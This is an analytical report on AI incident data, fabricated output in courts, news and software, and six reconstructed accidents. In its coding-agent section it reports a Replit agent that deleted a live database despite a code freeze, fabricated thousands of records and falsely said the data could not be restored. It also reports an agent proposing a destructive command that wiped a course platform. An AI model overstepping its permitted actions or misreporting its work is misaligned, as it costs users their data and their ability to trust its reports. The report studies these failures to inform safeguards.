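Fabrication was the main cause of 47 incidents, or 3.5%. Deployment failures were far more common. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure to fit the product to its users, and conclude that testing a model alone cannot predict most of the harms in their sample.

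The share of cases attributed to each cause depends on the rule that each case is assigned only one cause. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, but they note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response. If they had recorded every cause, the case would also have counted as an oversight failure.

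The coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, but researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. News reports may also over-represent causes that journalists can see. A reporter can establish that a chatbot was available to children, but can rarely find out why the model produced a particular sentence.

The agent registry shows how much the route to publication affects the results:

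| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but that figure would fall if security researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents became no safer. Accidents are mostly in the second row, where 95% of the records involve harm. People seldom publish reports of harmless mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents' mistakes do damage.

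Greater autonomy may increase the risk of harm, but the registry's records can't show whether it does. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares with real harm were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for partly autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

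The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a test of agents' security, has 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker planting instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database with no attacker involved. Developers can use the registry's 92 records of failures without an attacker as examples to build tests from.

### What organisations do after an incident

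In March 2026 Popchanovska and colleagues examined responses to AI incidents, using one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository. A language model extracted the reported responses, and the researchers classified those from 6,893 entries. They started from a list of safety measures that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks, and found nine kinds of response that the list did not treat separately. These included lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation, switching off a feature and denying responsibility.

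The added response types made up 37% of the classified responses in the AI Incident Database and 42% in the OECD's monitor. Only 288 of about 24,000 responses were public denial or avoidance. The articles tend to miss what companies do privately. Lawsuits are public, but retraining a model or changing an alert usually isn't, so the high share of legal responses partly reflects what reporters can see.

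The method also introduces errors. A second language model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and rated 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the rest had dropped a qualification, for example by presenting a company's claim about its own actions as fact. The study did not check whether organisations carried out the actions they announced or whether the same failure happened again, so it cannot show which responses work.

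### Fabricated output in five fields

Counts of fabrication are easier to interpret than general incident counts because someone can check whether a case, reference or software package exists. They still use very different units:

| Field | Finding | Out of | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | 2,334 cases by November 2026 | An unknown number of filings | Search of court decisions |
| News answers | 45% had a significant problem | More than 3,000 chatbot answers | Review by journalists |
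| Research papers | About 1.1% had an invented reference | 4,841 papers at one conference | Detection software and human checks |
| Software packages | 19.7% did not exist | 2.23 million recommendations | Comparison with lists of real packages |
| Government documents | At least seven invented references | More than 500 references in one report | Checks by reporters |

**Court filings.** Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the largest of these legal collections. He compiles it using referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database covers decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations, and leaves out fake citations with no link to AI. It also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).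 His page listed 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

The United States had 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October, or 68%, according to Vaquill AI. Charlotin told Robert that he covers the country well because its court records are easier to obtain, so this share is weak evidence that American filings contain more fabrications than others. Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

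Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but then had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have belonged to earlier periods. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Judges may also write fewer decisions about fake citations as the problem becomes familiar.

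British counts differ because their compilers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker had 76 confirmed and suspected UK cases on 3 September 2026 and 100 by 28 October. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in 2026 by searching published judgments from England and Wales. The Bureau's total covers one year and a smaller area, but it includes problems other than fabrication. In one case, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and asked for a text that would make a judge weep.

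Experienced lawyers can also cite fabricated cases. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor relied on an imaginary precedent before the High Court in London. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how it got there "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Search engines now show AI answers beside ordinary results, so the prosecutor could have found the fabricated case without opening a chatbot.

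A fake citation does not prove that someone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain how they got there, but said that no generative AI had written that section. The court removed the citations and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where they came from.

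Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that Axis Intelligence nevertheless included *State v. Smith* among the 48 cases in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry accurately described the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin. Its screening also requires an exact quotation from the judgment, but an accurate quotation may not support the category an editor or program assigns.

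Recording *State v. Smith* as free of AI would be equally wrong. In an earlier case, *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a brief with many nonexistent or inaccurate citations and dismissed the appeal. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that the lawyer told the justices at a hearing in February 2026 that he had not used AI, then admitted days later that he had. A database needs a category for cases of unknown origin. Without one, its editors must either count cases like *State v. Smith* as AI failures or leave them out, and both choices bias the total.

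The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed the answers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found significant problems in 45% of answers, a category much broader than fabrication. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, some of which were outdated facts rather than inventions. An earlier BBC test found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it used only the BBC's own journalists and questions, so the difference is not reliable evidence of a trend. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since then.

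**Research papers.** In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 invented references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting on machine learning. They appeared in more than 50 of the 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1%. If each paper had 50 references, about 0.04% of all references would be invented. Both percentages are minimums because they include only the inventions that GPTZero confirmed. As in the Nebraska case, an author may have copied a bad reference from elsewhere without using AI.

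**Software packages.** Programmers often build on packages, which are bundles of code published by other people. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The researchers generated the samples for the study, so these rates describe the models under test, not the code that programmers install.

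Invented package names are often predictable. When the researchers ran each prompt that had led to an invented name ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker who notices such a name can publish harmful software under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

**Government documents.** The evidence comes from individual documents. In May 2025 a US presidential commission published the *MAHA Report* on children's health, and reporters at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of its more than 500 references were to studies that did not appear to exist. The Washington Post found markers in some of the web addresses that suggested the use of OpenAI's software. Later that year the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed invented references. In both cases, someone outside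 the government found the problem by checking the sources. Seven may be a reasonable minimum for the US report, but it can't be used to estimate how common invented references are in government documents, because reporters had a reason to examine this one.

### The Epic sepsis model

A wrong prediction about a patient may not leave evidence that anyone can check, as a fake reference does. Epic, a large US supplier of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is best treated early. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before independent researchers had published a thorough test.

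Wong, Otles and colleagues carried out such a test for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. The table shows the results at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, with some cells calculated from the published figures:

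| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Patients with sepsis received a higher score than patients without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

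Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. Tuning the threshold can reduce either false alarms or missed cases, but only by increasing the other. It cannot raise the 63%, because that figure does not depend on a threshold. However, the study covered only Michigan's hospital system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere.

Researchers found this failure only by comparing the sepsis model's scores with outcomes for every patient, including the tens of thousands to whom nothing unusual had happened. No individual case would have revealed it. When the model gave no alert for a patient who later died of sepsis, the death looked like any other death from sepsis, and each false alarm took only a few minutes of a nurse's or doctor's time. News coverage followed the study, so a database built from news reports could not have given the first warning.

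### Rates, trends and events not yet seen

To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many chances there were to fail. Charlotin's 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of the court filings in which people used AI if there were 100,000 such filings, but only 0.02% if there were ten million. Charlotin doubts that the number is large, "all things considered", but his database can't confirm this. Researchers who generate the AI answers themselves, as Spracklen and colleagues did, know the exact total but don't observe ordinary use.

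A database that misses many harms can still show a trend if the share it records stays constant, because that share cancels out when researchers compare two years, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. But the share may change quickly. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their separate estimate of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. If both measured the same thing, the share of harms recorded would have had to grow about 3.6-fold in a year. The comparison is loose because most harmful conversations never lead to a reportable event, but it shows how far a database can exaggerate a trend.

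Adjusting for use helps, but the results remain uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues gave a 58.6% probability to their main conclusion, that chatbots had more such conversations but did less harm per conversation. They gave 9.8% to the possibility that harm per conversation had risen, and the data could not support a classification in the remaining 31.6%.

An empty category in a database is even weaker evidence. If a system completes n independent uses without an accident, the chance of an accident per use is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a million uses, the limit is roughly three in a million. An incident database does not record n, so it can't be used to calculate this limit. Even when n is known, the calculation fails if many copies of one model share a fault, because a million uses under ordinary conditions may never include a use that triggers it. Mandatory incident reporting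 could increase the share of harms that get recorded, but it cannot supply records of an accident that has not happened yet.

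## Case reports: accidents reconstructed step by step

Incident databases seldom record how several causes combined in one accident. Investigators can sometimes work this out from logs, video, documents and interviews. The six cases here involve two driverless cars, two programming agents and two US military operations. The public evidence ranges from a federal investigation with access to the car's data to a news story based on four anonymous sources. In the Minab case, it is doubtful that AI caused the accident at all.

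### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

The main source on the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified was driving itself along Mill Avenue, which was dry and lit by street lights. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking her bicycle across the road. The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 metres) away, but according to Streetsblog USA, pedestrians had crossed there before.

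The car combined readings from radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software kept changing its label for her and that each change reset its record of her movement. Without that record, the software could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive adds that Uber had not programmed the car to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

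| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software changed its label for her several times and lost track of her movement |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | It identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 0.2 | It warned the operator that the car was slowing down, and she grabbed the wheel |

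The gap between the last two rows was deliberate. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait for one second after it detected an emergency, so that false alarms would not make it brake hard. A rough calculation shows what that second cost. The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second. On a dry road, hard braking slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so:

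stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

The car covered 23 metres in about 1.3 seconds. Assuming the brakes acted instantly, full braking at any time in the first 4.3 seconds after detection would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 10 miles per hour. After the one-second wait, full braking could only have cut it to about 37 miles per hour.

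The car did not brake fully even then. KPBS (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that Uber had not designed its braking system to avoid an imminent collision. The Volvo had its own automatic brakes, but Uber had disabled them because they were incompatible with its self-driving system, leaving emergency braking to the operator.

The operator first told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until she called for help, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Later evidence showed that she had been watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune also reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as Cruise kept two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. One person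 therefore had to watch for a rare event, which people do poorly even in short laboratory experiments, with nobody to notice if her attention drifted.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Leveson's objection to root causes applies here, because the chain of causes could just as well start with the engineers who left the car without emergency braking or the managers who removed the second operator. Reversing either decision might have saved Herzberg. The facts are unusually well established because the car's logs and interior video don't depend on anyone's memory.

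Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests the fault was fixable with the technology of the time. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because the engineers already knew what the software had to recognise.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which describes the second collision as unavoidable. The software mistook the frontal impact for a side impact and moved the car forward about 20 feet (6 metres) to pull over, dragging the woman underneath.

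Pulling over is a safety feature, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. It is usually the right response to a scrape along the side. Here it caused further injury because the software had misclassified the collision and did not check whether someone was under the car before moving, and there was no driver inside to correct the mistake. The zirconium in the Fermi reactor was also a safety feature that caused harm.

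Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. The company and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose 195-page report is the main public source, to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*).

CarExpert reports that the Cruise employees who met officials in the days after the accident knew the taxi had dragged the woman. They relied on a video to show this, but it did not play properly. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said it had tried to send the full 45 seconds and blamed "internet connectivity issues". A bad connection explains why officials did not see the dragging, but employees could still have told them about it.

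The omission affected safety because an official who knew only about the first impact would see a human driver's crime followed by a collision the taxi couldn't avoid, and would have little reason to restrict the other taxis. But the dragging came from a decision by software used throughout Cruise's fleet, so another car could have done the same. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

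The lawyers found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024). Cruise paid for the report (Welch, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, 2024). Its many admissions are credible because they hurt Cruise, but the finding of no intentional deception, which helps Cruise, needs more caution. After a separate US Justice Department investigation, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to submitting a false report to influence a federal inquiry and agreed to pay $500,000.

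### Coding agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

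Lemkin posted the agent's messages during the episode. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, although he had repeatedly told it not to invent data.

The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin called it lying, but the messages don't show whether the agent had any goal in misleading him.

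The word "panicked" is no better as evidence. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, although its internal calculations had followed a different one. An investigator should therefore rely on the log of commands and check the agent's own account against it.

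Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode that let the agent plan without changing anything. Both sides agree on the deletion, but the evidence for the invented people and the false statement about the rollback comes from Lemkin's posts.

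A deletion in February 2026 is better documented, because the person responsible, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline with the commands. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. He was using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a record of everything it has created, but Grigorev had left that record on an old computer. Without it, Terraform began duplicating things that already existed.

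Grigorev stopped the process, asked the agent to remove the duplicates and copied the old record across. The agent loaded the record and proposed having Terraform destroy everything listed in it. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it proceed. But the record also listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored the database about a day later.

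| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | The live database, from a development session | The whole live platform, including its database |
| What was supposed to stop it | A written instruction to change nothing | The owner, who could refuse the command |
| Why that failed | No software enforced the instruction | The owner did not realise what the command covered |
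| What saved the data | A rollback that the agent had called impossible | A copy held by the cloud provider |
| Change afterwards | Separate development and live databases | Deletion protection; the owner runs destructive commands himself |

In both cases the agent had permission to delete data that its task did not require it to touch. Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's code freeze or the $2 million limit at Knight Capital. Grigorev's case shows that human approval doesn't solve the problem if the person approving a command can't tell what it will do. Deletion protection is more dependable because the database rejects a delete command from anyone until someone switches the protection off.

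### A Chinese cargo ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fullest summary of the sequence is by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*:

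1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
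4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The third step made the mistake harder to catch. Participants in the automation bias trials knew that their advice came from a machine and could have discounted it. The officers who read this report may not have known that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, because the report looked like any other intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated the report as accurate and officials worked out only later that AI had produced its contents.

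It is unclear whether the chatbot misread a source, for example by taking machine parts listed on the manifest for nuclear components, or made up the components when nothing in the intelligence pointed to them. The Maritime Executive describes the conclusion as invented, while Schuler writes only that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The type of error matters for prevention because requiring the chatbot to quote the relevant line of the manifest would help an analyst catch an invention but might not expose a misreading of an ambiguous term.

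A check of the original intelligence caught the mistake, which rereading the finished report would not have revealed. The public accounts do not explain what prompted the check. If a rule required it before any boarding, it would probably catch the next such mistake, but if it happened only because one official was suspicious, the next mistake might get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. Schuler adds that different organisations in the military use different AI systems and safety procedures.

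This account rests on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. No documents have been made public. Other outlets repeated CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

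### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a letter from 25 US senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Munitions experts identified fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the conflict known to use Tomahawks (Just Security).

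Suspicion understandably fell on AI within days. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, the Pentagon had used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps plan strikes, to identify its most important targets. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. On 6 March a local news site reported that an AI program had flagged the school from archived data, and AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* repeated the claim. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question how far the military had relied on AI in Iran.

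Later reporting points to old data and human decisions. According to the preliminary findings of a military investigation, reported by The New York Times (2026) on 11 March, officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. The Washington Post's sources, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), similarly described a probable error in the target list.

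In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

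The military had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the software used to prepare targets contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings in a rush to supply targets, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency". The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

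In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that sources familiar with the campaign blamed the people who build target lists. The military normally used AI mainly to help find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target that planners would have chosen in advance. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a close comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. That depends on how the military set up the system. An AI program that compared the target list with current maps might well have flagged the school, but one that read only the official database would have repeated the database's error.

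AI could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to review each before approving it. Albergotti reports that military experts expected human reviewers to check each target in the last 24 to 48 hours. But speed on the first day cannot explain why nobody had corrected the entry since 2019, or why commanders overrode the warnings after weeks of planning.

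*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These strikes make an explanation without AI more plausible, since the military had made comparable mistakes before it used AI on this scale, but they do not show what happened in Minab.

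On the evidence so far, the strike would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, so it would not meet the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. This is provisional because the investigation's findings are still secret. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

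CNN's sources also said the military had not ordered the usual third stage of review, in which analysts examine all available intelligence about a strike. An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency. The officials agree that the data were outdated, but it is less certain how much the targeting software contributed.

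### What the six cases can show

| Case | Failure modes | Safeguard that failed | Safeguard that held | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Brittle perception; missing safeguard; misplaced trust | Operator watching the road | None | High: federal inquiry with the car's data and video |
| Cruise, 2023 | Brittle perception; missing safeguard | Pulling over after a collision; disclosure to regulators | Suspension of the permit, 22 days later | Fairly high: large document review, but paid for by Cruise |
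| Replit, 2025 | Over-broad permissions; fabricated output | Written code freeze | Rollback | Medium: both sides confirm the deletion, but only the user describes the rest |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Over-broad permissions; misplaced trust | Owner's approval of the command; automatic backups | Copy held by the cloud provider | Fairly high: timeline with the commands, but from the owner alone |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Fabricated or misread output; misplaced trust | Analyst's check of the chatbot's answer | Late check of the original intelligence | Low: four anonymous sources and no documents |
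| Minab, 2026 | Bad data; faulty integration; AI's role unproven | Repeated site reviews; warnings about old intelligence | None | Medium on outdated data, low on AI's role |

A well-documented case can establish how a failure happens. The Tempe logs show that changing an object's label can erase the information needed to predict its path, and engineers can check other driving software for the same fault. One case is also enough to disprove a general claim, as the Replit deletion did for the claim that a written instruction reliably stops an agent from changing live data.

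The six cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Albergotti notes that one accident led Uber to close its self-driving programme and that a similar one ended Cruise's service in San Francisco, although self-driving cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Testing that comparison requires knowing how many miles each group drove, which accident reports do not include.

These cases also overrepresent failures of human oversight. In most of them, a person failed to catch an error in time, whereas when an analyst corrects a chatbot's mistake at once, there is no accident and usually no news story. The public learned of the near boarding only because the mistake got as far as aircraft in the air and four people then talked to reporters.

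Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 800 of them carry a warning about old intelligence, and five of those 800 targets are wrong. (These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public.) Before the strike, the warning about the school would have looked like the other 799, and a commander who ignored any one of them would have been right more than 99% of the time.

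This does not excuse the decision. If each check took half an hour, all 800 warnings would take 400 hours to check, which 50 analysts could finish in one eight-hour day. A fair judgement compares the effort of checking every warning with the harm that checking could be expected to prevent, using only what people knew at the time.

Investigators can also reduce hindsight bias by examining occasions when nothing went wrong. If operators often watched their phones on test drives that ended safely, the fault in Tempe lay largely in how Uber supervised the job, whereas if the operator's behaviour that night was exceptional, more of the responsibility was hers. Uber's managers could have used recordings from the cameras in its cars to find out before the crash how often operators watched their phones, but they rarely reviewed them.

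## Testing and monitoring: what the operating record shows

Suppose a company tests an AI system 10,000 times and sees no dangerous failures. The system may still be dangerous, because a rare failure might not come up in 10,000 tries. If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance that all n tests go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

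(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise read too much into a report of no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

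After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. At that limit, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure. One failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

A developer can run millions of automated tests on a chatbot, but road tests of a car are much slower. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match them. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their answer for a record with no deaths:

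3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive far enough. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so strictly, every update that changes how the car drives restarts the count of test miles.

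### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles required if there are no deaths, but the record includes at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. It killed someone in one of the cars, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. With one death in the record, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates. Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put the necessary distance at a billion miles in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

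Crashes with an injury are common enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact.

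Since these are a company's figures about its own product, an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, because human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Only 22% of the 736 met this standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

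By this method Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the two analyses give almost the same percentage:

| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
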